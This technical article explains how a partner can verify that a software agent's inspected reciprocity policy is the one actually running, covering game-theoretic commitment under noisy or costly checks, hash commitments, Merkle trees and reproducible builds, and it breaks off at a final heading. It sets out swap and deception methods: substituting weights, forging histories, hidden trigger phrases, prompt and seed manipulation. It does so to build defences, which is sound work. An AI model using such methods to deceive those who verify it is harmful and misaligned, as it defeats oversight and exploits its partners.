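# Proving that an inspected reciprocity policy is the one actually deployed

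## The difference between showing a cooperation rule and being bound by it

A reciprocity policy is a rule that makes an agent's cooperation depend on what its partner does. The simplest is "I cooperate if you do." Software agents that trade, negotiate or share resources on someone's behalf can follow such rules. Because a program is a file, the deployer (the party that shows the policy and runs the agent) can share a copy before anything is at stake. The partner (the party that inspects the policy and decides whether to cooperate) can then study it. But the deployer can still make a swap, which means running a different policy from the one the partner inspected, and the partner may find out only after it has lost something.

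Engineers have several ways to guard against a deployer swapping the inspected model for another. The deployer can publish a short value that commits it to the model's weights in advance. Someone else can repeat the computation to check the output. Some processors sign statements about the program they are running, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a given model produced a given output without revealing anything else about the model. Whether any of this should change the partner's mind is a question of game theory as much as cryptography.

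### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game, later named the "prisoner's dilemma", a hundred times in a row. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game requires only that a player's four payoffs be ranked in this order, from best to worst: exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited while cooperating. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a higher payoff (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who both see this get 1 each when they could have had 3.

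Repeating a game can give players a reason to cooperate. In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play one another over hundreds of rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, even though all the entrants had the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is clear enough for others to predict. In a later rerun it came only fourteenth out of fifty. The incentive it creates is still not in doubt, but that incentive depends on commitment. As Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, if one player commits to tit-for-tat, the other's best choice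 is to cooperate.

### Engineered and learned reciprocity

Tit-for-tat can be stated in one sentence because the game has only two moves, labelled "cooperate" and "defect". In most settings, actions have no such labels, and cooperating requires a long sequence of them. A policy is a function that takes the state of the game and returns a probability for each available action. This function is now usually computed by a neural network, whose output depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Changing the weights changes the policy, even if the surrounding code stays the same.

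Lerer and Peysakhovich engineered a tit-for-tat agent for such settings. They trained two policies in self-play, where an agent practises against a copy of itself. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and the selfish one maximises only its own. A hand-written rule switches between them. At each step the agent estimates by simulation how much its partner gained by not making the cooperative move, and adds that gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. They tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid where a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Two of these agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for a pair of unconditional cooperators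 and 2 for a selfish pair. A partner facing the engineered agent scored 33 points more by cooperating than by cheating, whereas one facing an unconditional cooperator scored 41 points more by cheating.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did without the switching rule. During training, their agent receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its own "niceness" and its partner's. A second network estimates niceness from how much each of the partner's actions raises or lowers the agent's expected future reward. This network had no definition of defection, but in Coins it rated taking the wrong coin at −0.35 and taking one's own at almost exactly zero. In Cleanup, a five-player game where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, a selfish learner placed among four of these agents began leading trips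 to clean the river. When the researchers then trained copies of that learner together without reciprocators, the copies went back to free-riding. In Coins, the method fell short of Lerer and Peysakhovich's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think this is because switching between two sharply different policies sends the partner a clearer signal than their method does. Their method works better where no exact simulator of the game exists, or where cooperation comes in degrees.

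The engineered and learned agents differ less than a partner inspecting their policies might hope. Anyone can read the engineered agent's switching rule, but if someone replaces the file that holds its cooperative policy with a copy of the selfish one, the agent takes every coin it can while the rule stays the same. The learned agent has no readable rule, since its reciprocity is somewhere in the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trained strategies "rather opaque". A partner can run them and count how often they return cooperation or punish defection, but those counts apply only to the file that was tested.

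### A partner who moves first

Suppose the game takes place once, the partner moves first, and the deployer's agent answers. A buyer who has paid for a car and is waiting for the title is in this position. So was the farmer in David Hume's version of the problem, who would not help with his neighbour's harvest today because he expected no help with his own tomorrow. The deployer has displayed a reciprocity policy that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. What each side earns depends on the partner's move and on what is really running:

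| | The displayed policy runs | A policy that always defects runs |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | partner 3, deployer 3 | partner 0, deployer 5 |
| Partner defects | partner 1, deployer 1 | partner 1, deployer 1 |

If the partner has cooperated, swapping the displayed policy for one that always defects raises the deployer's payoff from 3 to 5. If the partner has defected, both policies defect in return, so the swap makes no difference. The deployer therefore never loses by swapping and sometimes gains 2. A partner who works this out will ignore the displayed policy, compare a payoff of 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defect.

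The deployer then gets 1. If the deployer could not swap policies, the partner would compare 3 with 1 and cooperate, and the deployer would get 3. Being able to cheat therefore reduces the deployer's payoff by 2 as well. An honest deployer loses as much as a dishonest one, because the partner cannot tell them apart. Both would do better if they could not swap policies and the partner could verify this.

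Reputation can partly substitute for a binding commitment. Suppose the same two parties may meet again, and the partner would answer a single exploitation by defecting forever. Swapping the policy then brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, while honesty brings 3 each time, so honesty comes out ahead if the chance of a further round is above one half. Two established firms can easily meet that condition, but it is demanding for software agents, which a deployer can create, use once and delete. Leskelä raises a further weakness in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Where stakes grow over time, an agent of any character has reason to behave well while they are low, so a clean record is weak evidence of how it will act when they are highest.

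### Cheap talk and credible commitment

Economists call statements like the deployer's display "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines this as talk that does not directly affect payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it more fully as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker wants to be believed only if the claim is true. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, whose ability may be high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

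The deployer is the second Sally. If it means to run the displayed policy, it wants the partner to believe in that policy, since belief is worth 3 rather than 1. If it means to swap, it wants exactly the same belief, which is then worth 5 rather than 1. It makes no difference that the display is a complete set of weights and not a sentence in English. Sending the file costs next to nothing and takes no option away from the sender. (Farrell and Rabin do remark that real people lie less than game theory suggests they should. A partner may reasonably extend some trust to a bare display, and how much trust is enough depends on the payoffs.)

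Committing to a cooperation rule is different from showing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries significant costs, and calls the commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Belief alone seems too weak a test, because a deployer could fool its partner into believing. A better definition of a credible commitment is a real restriction on one's own future conduct, backed by evidence that gives others good reason to believe it will hold.

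*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) explains why the prisoner's dilemma calls for a binding commitment. The players already know everything about the game, so better communication cannot help them. But if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other strictly prefers to cooperate, and the dilemma is gone. The paper distinguishes "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change their payoffs. In the example, a hard device would prevent the agent from answering cooperation with defection. A soft device would penalise doing so, and if detection were certain, any penalty above 2 would be enough. The paper also warns that conditional commitments are typically much harder for a single party to construct than unconditional ones, because they bind it to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

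According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), games between programs that take each other's source code as input allow credible commitments that ordinary games do not. The theory of such games assumes that the code an opponent reads is the code that runs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) stipulates that every agent carries a valid copy of its own code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses one symbol for both the program that acts and the text the opponent reads, so its notation cannot represent an agent that shows one program and runs another. In practice, Hammond and colleagues note, people who deploy agents might claim to run one kind while using another.

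### What the deployer controls, and what the partner needs to know

It is best to assume the worst case, which is also the ordinary one, in which the deployer owns the machine the agent runs on. The deployer holds the weights and can copy, edit or replace them at any time. It also controls the network connection, so every message to or from the agent passes through the deployer. The partner has the file it inspected, the messages it sent and received, and its own computers. It cannot look inside the deployer's machine.

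Against such a deployer, "the agent runs the policy you saw" breaks up into five separate claims. The partner needs all of them.

1. *This is the policy I inspected.* Otherwise the deployer can load a defecting network under the same file name.
2. *It ran.* The right weights can sit untouched on a disk while some other program picks the move. If the policy chooses at random, this claim has to cover the random draw too, because a deployer who dislikes one result could run the policy again until a better one turns up.
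3. *It saw the true history.* A deployer can feed a perfectly genuine tit-for-tat program the false report that the partner defected. The program defects, just as its rule requires, and the deployer collects 5.
4. *Its output became the action.* The policy returns "cooperate" and the deployer sends "defect", or sends nothing.
5. *It will stay in place.* The partner moves first. Evidence that arrives together with the agent's answer arrives after the partner has taken its risk, so the partner needs some assurance beforehand about a computation that has not happened yet.

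The deployer can gain the same 2 points from a gap in any one of these as from a gap in all five. Strong cryptographic proof of the weights' identity does not prevent the deployer from forging the history, and even with a flawless record of past moves, the deployer can still change the policy just before the next move.

### A perfect match with a bad policy

Proving all five claims assures the partner that the rule it inspected is the rule that acts, but not that the rule is a good one. A policy could satisfy every claim if it cooperated in every situation the partner thought to test but defected when a particular phrase appeared in a message. A deployer that built in this trigger before handing over the file would not need to swap in a different policy later.

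The fault can also be accidental. Eccles and colleagues found that their niceness estimates were uninformative for actions the partner had rarely taken during training, and that without a correction for this, their agents brought about cooperation less consistently. A learned reciprocator may misread a partner unlike the ones it trained with. Leskelä adds that an agent could have changed something relevant in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection, which no study of the weights would reveal. The partner has to look for all of these problems during the inspection or through separate checks on the surroundings, because a later proof that the same file ran will be valid whether or not they are present.

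## How reliable the proof must be before cooperation pays

Any check on a deployer can pass a swapped policy or fail a genuine one, and it takes time or money. How reliable the check must be depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. This is easy to work out from the payoffs in the running example of the partner who moves first. The figures for that example, here and below, come from arithmetic on those payoffs, not from published results.

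### Belief and forgery thresholds

Let *p* be the probability the partner assigns to the displayed policy being the one running. Cooperating brings the partner 3 if it is and 0 if it isn't, so 3*p* on average. Defecting brings 1, so the partner should cooperate if *p* is at least 1/3.

That bar is low only because the partner risks 1 to gain 2. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a harsher case, in which Alice can hand $100,000 of savings to an AI assistant. She earns $25,000 if the assistant cooperates and loses all her savings if it defects, so she should want to be at least 80% sure that it will cooperate.

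Now suppose the partner can run a check before it moves, and cooperates only if the deployer passes. The forgery probability *f* is the chance that a deployer that has made a swap passes anyway. Assume for the moment that an honest deployer always passes, and so earns 3. A deployer that makes a swap earns 5 if the forgery works and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 1 + 4*f*. Honesty is at least as good if 1 + 4*f* ≤ 3, which means *f* ≤ 1/2. Below that level, an honest deployer and a partner that follows the check are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own plan.

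A check that misses half of all swaps would be useless in most real dealings. If a successful swap were worth 201 instead of 5, the condition would become 1 + 200*f* ≤ 3, and *f* could be no more than 1%. A deployer who can produce evidence in private and submit only what passes can also retry, and a forgery that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. The limit on *f* therefore applies to the chance that any attempt in the encounter succeeds.

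There is also a second, worse equilibrium. If the partner is convinced that every deployer swaps, it will attribute any pass to a successful forgery and defect, so the deployer has no reason to be honest. This mutual distrust can persist at any *f* above zero, but not at *f* = 0, because then only an honest deployer can pass and a partner who sees a pass does better by cooperating.

The requirement for a partner who is suspicious but not certain falls in between. If it thinks one deployer in ten is honest, a pass raises its belief that this deployer is honest to at least 1/3 as long as *f* is below about 22%. If it thinks one in a hundred is honest, *f* has to be below about 2%. A check that is reliable enough to maintain honesty in a mostly honest market may therefore be far too weak to restore it in a mostly dishonest one.

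### Bagwell's argument

So far the honest deployer has always passed. Give the check a false-rejection rate above zero, so that an honest deployer occasionally fails, and something odd happens. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a leader who acts first and a follower who sees the leader's action imperfectly, and found that even a slight amount of noise eliminates the leader's advantage. In the running example the deployer is the leader, since it settles which policy will run before the partner makes its move. The argument goes like this:

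1. Suppose the deployer is certain to be honest, and the partner knows it.
2. The check comes back as a failure. A swap would explain that, but the partner has already ruled a swap out, so it concludes that the check made a mistake.
3. The partner therefore cooperates after a failure just as it does after a pass, and the check has no effect on what it does.
4. The deployer foresees this, swaps, and collects 5 instead of 3.

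There is therefore no equilibrium in which the deployer is certain to be honest. If both sides use pure strategies (plans with no randomness), the only equilibrium left is the bad one, where the deployer swaps out the inspected policy and the partner always defects. This is true whether the rate of false rejections is one in ten or one in a billion.

False rejections cause the trouble, not forgeries. If an honest deployer can never fail, step 2 no longer holds, because a failure proves a swap even to a partner who had been sure there was none.

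### What a mixed equilibrium restores

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. With those allowed, the game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise in the signal is small. Their theory of how players choose among equilibria selects this one. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example by machine. When the signal is right 99% of the time, the leader never commits in one equilibrium, rarely commits in a second and nearly always commits in a third. The third exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

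The running example can be solved by hand. Let the check err with probability ε in each direction. The partner cooperates after every pass, and after a failure it cooperates only some of the time. For it to be willing to go either way after a failure, its belief at that point must be exactly 1/3. If the deployer is honest with probability *h*, a failure comes from an honest deployer with probability *h*ε and from a swap with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − ε). The second has to be twice the first, which gives

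*h* = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The deployer must also be indifferent between deploying honestly and swapping, or it would not randomise. Let *y* be the probability that the partner cooperates after a failure. The partner then cooperates with an honest deployer with probability (1 − ε) + ε*y*, and with a swapper with probability ε + (1 − ε)*y*. Each cooperation is worth 2 extra to the honest deployer and 4 extra to the swapper, so the first probability must be double the second. That gives *y* = (1 − 3ε)/(2 − 3ε).

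| Error in each direction | Deployer is honest | Partner cooperates after a failure | Deployer's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 49% | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 82% | 41% | 2.88 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 67% | 29% | 2.71 | 2.00 |
| 33⅓% | 50% | 0% | 2.33 | 1.50 |

At a 1% error rate, both sides get nearly the full payoff of 3. Above one third, the deployer gains by swapping out the inspected policy even if the partner defects after every failed check, so distrust is the only remaining outcome. At every error rate, the partner bears most of the loss, even though the deployer is the one who cheats.

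If the forgery rate *f* differs from the false rejection rate *r*, the deployer's honesty becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *f* + 2*r*). When both rates are 1%, eliminating forgery raises honesty only from 98.02% to 98.04%, while eliminating false rejections raises it to 100%. When forgery is already this rare, an engineer with a limited budget should spend it on making sure that honest deployers pass.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that commitment can also survive noise in games with many players. When noise is small, at least one outcome of the noiseless game is always approximated, provided the payoffs contain no coincidental ties. The running example has such a tie (the deployer gets 1 from a defecting partner whatever policy it runs), but commitment still survives in the equilibrium shown in the table.

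A partner forgives half of all failed checks because it cannot commit to punishing every one. If it could, say by running software that defects after every failed check and that nobody can override, a deployer who knew this would always be honest. At a 1% error rate, both sides would then average 2.98. The partner would gain 0.04 by giving up its discretion at that error rate, and 0.35 at a 10% error rate.

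### The test with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested whether people behave as Bagwell's argument predicts, using 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin. A leader chose whether to commit, and a follower chose whether to yield or resist. If the leader committed, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40 when the follower yielded, and 1.60 and 0.80 when the follower resisted. If the leader did not commit, they earned 6.40 and 3.20 when the follower yielded, and 3.20 and 4.80 when the follower resisted.

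Forty students played with a perfect signal, forty with a signal that was right 99% of the time and forty with one that was right 90% of the time. Each student played five rounds, each against a different opponent. In the noisy groups, the leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of a hundred numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside of the envelope. The follower had to answer before opening it. Since play with the 90% signal was still changing after five rounds, the researchers ran another session of ten rounds with 22 new students.

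| Signal is right | Leaders who committed, first round | Leaders who committed, last round | Commitment met by yielding, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

In the first round Bagwell's prediction looks respectable, at least where the noise was large enough to notice. With experience it fails. His pure equilibrium has followers ignoring the signal and always resisting, yet of the 212 followers' decisions made after a signal of commitment, only 16 were to resist. People treated the signal as if it were the fact. Leaders learned this and committed more. (The perfect-signal group did slightly worse than the 99% group, apparently because the game was so simple that some students got bored and tried other things.)

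The mixed equilibrium fits the data better. It predicts that leaders commit 99% and 90% of the time under the two noise levels. In the last rounds they committed 95% and 82% of the time, and the differences from the prediction were not statistically significant. With 20 and 11 leaders, though, this is a weak test. Too few committed leaders were shown as uncommitted to reveal much about how followers respond to that signal, so the data barely test the half of the theory that concerns a failed check.

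In *Noisy leadership*, a later experiment by Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), followers saw the leader's move either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers saw the move more often, but did not fully exploit their position. Both experiments used human subjects, and a software partner that computes equilibria exactly might be less likely than a student to treat a signal as accurate.

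### When the partner has to pay for the check

Suppose now that the check never errs but takes *c* from the partner each time, in fees, computing power or time, depending on the method. A partner who is sure of the deployer's honesty learns nothing by checking, so it won't check, and a deployer who knows this will swap in a different policy. This undermines the deployer's commitment, as noise did in Bagwell's argument.

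Morgan and Várdy proved in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005) that any cost of observing a commitment, however small, completely destroys its value in contests, where two sides spend effort to win a prize. Their typical case is a lobbying battle. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), they generalised the result to many standard games, including games where firms compete by setting quantities or prices.

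Kovařík and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion about Alice and Bobble. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble supplies a defecting assistant 7% of the time. Alice pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. The paper proves that sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player.

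The running example has the same structure. If the deployer is honest with probability *h*, the partner gets 3*h* by cooperating blindly. If it checks first and cooperates only with an honest deployer, it gets 3*h* + (1 − *h*) − *c*, which is the same amount when *h* = 1 − *c*. The deployer gets 3 by being honest. If the partner checks with probability *s*, swapping the policy earns the deployer 1 when the partner checks and 5 when it doesn't, an average of 5 − 4*s*, which equals 3 when *s* is one half. If checking reduces the partner's payoff by 0.1, the deployer is honest 90% of the time and the partner checks half the time.

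Halving the cost of a check, *c*, would halve the number of swaps but not change how often the partner checks, because the deployer's rate of swapping depends on the cost of a check, while the partner's rate of checking depends on what the deployer stands to gain from swapping. The partner's average payoff is 3 − 3*c*, so each unit added to *c* lowers it by three, half a unit through spending on checks and the rest through swaps. The deployer gets 3 as long as *c* is no higher than 2/3. At that limit the deployer is honest only 1/3 of the time, the lowest rate at which cooperation is worth the risk to the partner. Above it, cooperation collapses and both get 1. The deployer therefore benefits from bringing the cost of a check under the limit, but not from lowering it further.

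The two results differ because the leader in a contest can choose any amount of effort, and its payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. The leader therefore has no reason to randomise, so its choice is predictable and nobody will pay to see it. For a deployer choosing which of two files to load, both choices can be equally good, so it can randomise between them, which gives its partner something to find out. Morgan and Várdy cite earlier work by Várdy showing that such randomising restores commitment in games with a finite number of moves. The trust game is therefore the closer model for a plain swap. Commitment may also survive in contests, since Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that preserves it fully if the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

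Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) raise a simpler objection to all of these paradoxes in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. The paradoxes require a follower who has no doubt about what the leader did. Real people and firms always have some doubt, if only about the other side's rationality or preferences, so checking what the leader did is worth something to them.

In the running example, little doubt is needed. Suppose a fraction *d* of deployers will swap no matter what, out of malice or incompetence. If all the others are honest, a check saves the partner *d* on average, so the partner will always check at any price below *d* (provided honest deployers are common enough to make the deal worthwhile). The other deployers are then better off being honest, and nobody needs to randomise. This also works with a noisy check. If the check has a 1% error rate in each direction,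 then once about 2% of deployers always swap, the partner should defect after every failed check, and the other deployers will be honest. *The Fragility of Commitment* also reports that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. The presence of a few deployers who always swap seems a more natural explanation of why checks work than a deployer who deliberately swaps 2% of the time.

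### A genuine policy that cooperates just often enough

The deployer can also display a less generous policy and run it faithfully. Suppose the policy answers cooperation with cooperation only with probability *x*. A partner that has already inspected it will still cooperate if its expected payoff, 3*x*, is at least the 1 it would get by refusing. The deployer earns 5 − 2*x* from a cooperating partner, so it does best with *x* = 1/3 and earns 4.33. The partner then averages 1, the same as if it had refused, and cannot recover the cost of the inspection. It therefore stops inspecting, and the deployer no longer has a reason to cooperate at all.

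Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) proved in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this happens generally. If the check reveals only a policy's probabilities, not the action it will take, and the checked agent sees its partner's move before acting, then allowing the check creates no equilibrium that is better for both. The running example meets both conditions whenever the displayed policy is random.

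The theorem assumes that a partner who has inspected a policy always takes the best deal then available. A partner who could commit in advance to reject anything short of full reciprocity, or who could learn the random draw before moving, would not have this problem. Being able to trust by degrees can also help. In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice lends $100,000 and the two sides split a profit of $40,000. If she can only trust fully or refuse, Bob can cut his robot's cooperation rate to about 83% before she refuses, which leaves her with no expected profit. If she can also choose a safer, less profitable arrangement without the robot being able to tell, he has to stop at about 88%, because below that she would switch to it and he would earn less. At 88%, Alice expects enough profit to make cheap checking worthwhile again.

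All these models, like the theory of open-source games, assume that the inspected agent is the one that acts. Kovařík and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of the 2023 paper.

### Where reputation is weak

Reputation can replace proof only if the chance of a further round is above one half. In a single encounter, or in the last round of a longer relationship, that chance is zero, and the deployer's only reason not to swap is the check. If both sides know which round is last, the partner expects a swap in that round and defects. Honesty in the round before then earns no reward, so the partner should expect a swap there too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

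Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied leaders whose followers have seen only a limited number of their past moves. They found that when a leader's ideal strategy is random, in most games with some common interest it is not robust to even slight uncertainty about what the strategy is. The ideal strategy is at the edge of what the follower will accept, so a finite sample can easily fall on the wrong side. A policy that cooperates exactly a third of the time will appear to cooperate less often than that in roughly half of all long records. The leader does better with a slightly more generous strategy, and its payoff gets closer to the ideal as its record grows. A newly created agent has no record, so it must either be noticeably generous or prove its policy some other way.

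Hidden actions weaken reputation even between parties who deal with each other often. The threshold of one half holds only if the partner notices every swap, and it may miss some if its returns are noisy or the harm shows up months later. Suppose the partner notices a swap with probability *q* in each round and then defects forever. Honesty pays only if the chance of a further round is at least 1/(1 + *q*). With *q* at 10%, that chance has to be 91%. A check on each move that raised *q* to 50% would lower the required chance to 67%, so even a check that misses many swaps can be worth having where reputation already provides some incentive to be honest.

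## Committing to the exact policy that was inspected

A partner first needs to know that the policy file the deployer holds is the one the partner inspected. It helps if the deployer publishes, before anything is at stake, a short value that only one set of weights can match. A matching file name proves nothing, and asking for a fresh copy doesn't help either, since the deployer can keep a clean copy just for answering such requests.

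### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. The function is collision resistant, meaning that nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. This matters because the deployer could prepare a cooperative policy and a selfish one together before showing either. With a 256-bit hash, finding a matching pair by trial takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten trillion years for a machine making a billion billion attempts a second.

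Suppose the policy is a small neural network with 2,000 weights of four bytes each. The two sides proceed as follows.

1. The deployer serialises the network, which means writing it out as one string of bytes in an agreed order. A 192-byte header gives the shape and number format of each layer, because the same 2,000 numbers could fill a 40-by-50 matrix or a 50-by-40 one. The file comes to 8,192 bytes.
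2. The deployer cuts the file into eight blocks of 1,024 bytes and hashes each block.
3. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, then two, then one. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
4. It signs the root, which is only 32 bytes long, and publishes it.
5. The partner repeats the first three steps on the copy it inspected and compares roots.

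A single hash of the whole file would work just as well for a file this small. The tree is useful when someone needs to check one part of a large model. To show that block 3 belongs under the root, the deployer sends that block and three hashes (of block 4, blocks 1–2 and blocks 5–8), and the partner recomputes the root from them and checks that it matches. For a model with a billion blocks, 30 hashes are enough.

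The Merkle root is a weight commitment. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) defines a commitment as binding if nobody can alter the committed content later, and hiding if the content stays secret. A Merkle root is binding as long as the hash function resists collisions. It is not reliably hiding, because a partner who suspects that the deployer uses one of ten known policies can hash all ten and look for a match. The deployer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the hash input and revealing it only to open the commitment.

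Comparing roots also never rejects an honest deployer's file, because that file always gives the right root. This matters because at low error rates, false rejections weaken a commitment more than forgeries do.

The partner has to compute the root itself or get it from someone it trusts. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, anyone can recompute the root from a public copy of the model, and the party running the model must never supply it.

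### What the weights leave open

A matching root fixes only the weights. Solberg adds a second hash for all the constants outside the weights, because a server that could choose those constants could change the computation.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof system for language models that companies offer over the internet, goes further by listing everything a provider must commit to. The list can serve as a checklist for a reciprocity policy, and the examples below are constructed for that purpose.

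| What else to fix | How the weights can match while the policy differs | Entry in *FlashProve-Next* |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The engineered tit-for-tat agent has its punishment threshold set below zero, so it plays the selfish policy from the start. | Graph of the computation |
| Number format | The program reads the same bytes as different numbers. | Format and scale of the stored weights |
| Preprocessing of observations | A filter swaps the two coin colours in Coins, so the cooperative network takes its partner's coins. | Tokenizer and preprocessing |
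| Memory update | The memory never erases a defection, so tit-for-tat turns into permanent retaliation. | Outside the configuration: a chain of hashes links each turn to the last |
| Prompt | A hidden line tells a language-model agent that this partner has cheated before. | Templates and hidden prompts |
| Sampling rule | The network rates cooperation at 60%. Taking the likeliest action always cooperates, while drawing at random defects 40% of the time. | Sampling rule |
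| Source of randomness | The deployer tries one random seed after another until the draw comes out as "defect". | Sampling key, plus random numbers from both sides |
| Update rule | The agent keeps training after the inspection and learns to free-ride. | None |

The number format is easy to overlook because the file is identical whichever format is used to read it. For example, the hexadecimal bytes 3F80 represent 1.0 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, but 1.875 in FP16, another 16-bit format.

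Prompts can change unintentionally. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one of their models inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text for the same question, and up to 37.6% of prompts produced diverging answers in comparisons that would otherwise have agreed completely. A commitment therefore has to cover the template and any value it fills in. Solberg has the client convert the text into tokens itself and insist on seeing the full sequence, so that a proof fails if its sequence begins with hidden tokens.

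The design must specify who chooses the randomness, because retries can make even a rare defection likely. In Solberg's design, the seed is a hash of a fresh random number from the client, the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings, which leaves the server nothing to choose. The server can still refuse to answer until a favorable seed comes up, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. Song's design also mixes in a random number from the provider, and Song acknowledges that it does not stop the provider from redrawing that number. Retries hardly matter for a model that writes essays, but when a policy's random draw decides between cooperating and defecting, the partner should insist on a design that rules them out.

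Song assumes the weights stay fixed once the provider has published the commitment, so Song's list has no update rule. A reciprocity policy that learns during play breaks that assumption. The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights during the encounter. Otherwise the deployer has to commit to the training procedure as well, publish a new root after each update, and show that each set of weights follows from the one before. Even then, the partner has inspected only the initial policy.

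Song combines all the entries into one identifier, a salted hash of both the weight commitments and a separate commitment to the parts that change often, such as hidden prompts. Replacing a prompt changes the identifier but not the weight commitments, so a partner who noted the old identifier will see that something has changed.

### From source code to the program that runs

A partner reads source code, but a computer usually runs a binary, which a compiler produces from that code. A hash of the binary tells the partner little unless the partner can link the binary to the source code. With reproducible builds, the same source code, compiler version and settings always produce the same binary, down to the last bit, so the partner can compile the code it read and compare hashes.

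Ordinary build tools often fail this test because they write the time or the folder name into the binary, process files in whatever order the disk lists them, or generate random identifiers. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to pin every build component by its hash and use tools designed for repeatable output.

Few developers do this, even where security depends on it. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 programs built for trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the machine's operator and let outsiders verify what is running. Of these, 88 lacked published source code, a published reference value to compare a build with, or both. The researchers could reproduce ten of the other 27, three of them only after the developers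 supplied unpublished information. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they did not prioritise reproducibility or did not consider it at all. A partner should therefore try the build during the inspection, while it can still withdraw.

In an attestable build, a build program inside protected hardware compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source code's hash to the hash of the binary it produced. According to *Kettle* (2026), this saves the work of reproducing the binary exactly, but requires more trust than a reproducible build because it relies on the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses attestable builds for secret software. The verifier sees only the hashes and a signed statement about the program's properties.

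A policy written as a short script has no binary of its own, so the partner can hash the script directly. The commitment should also cover the interpreter and libraries that run it.

### Why identical policies can give different numbers

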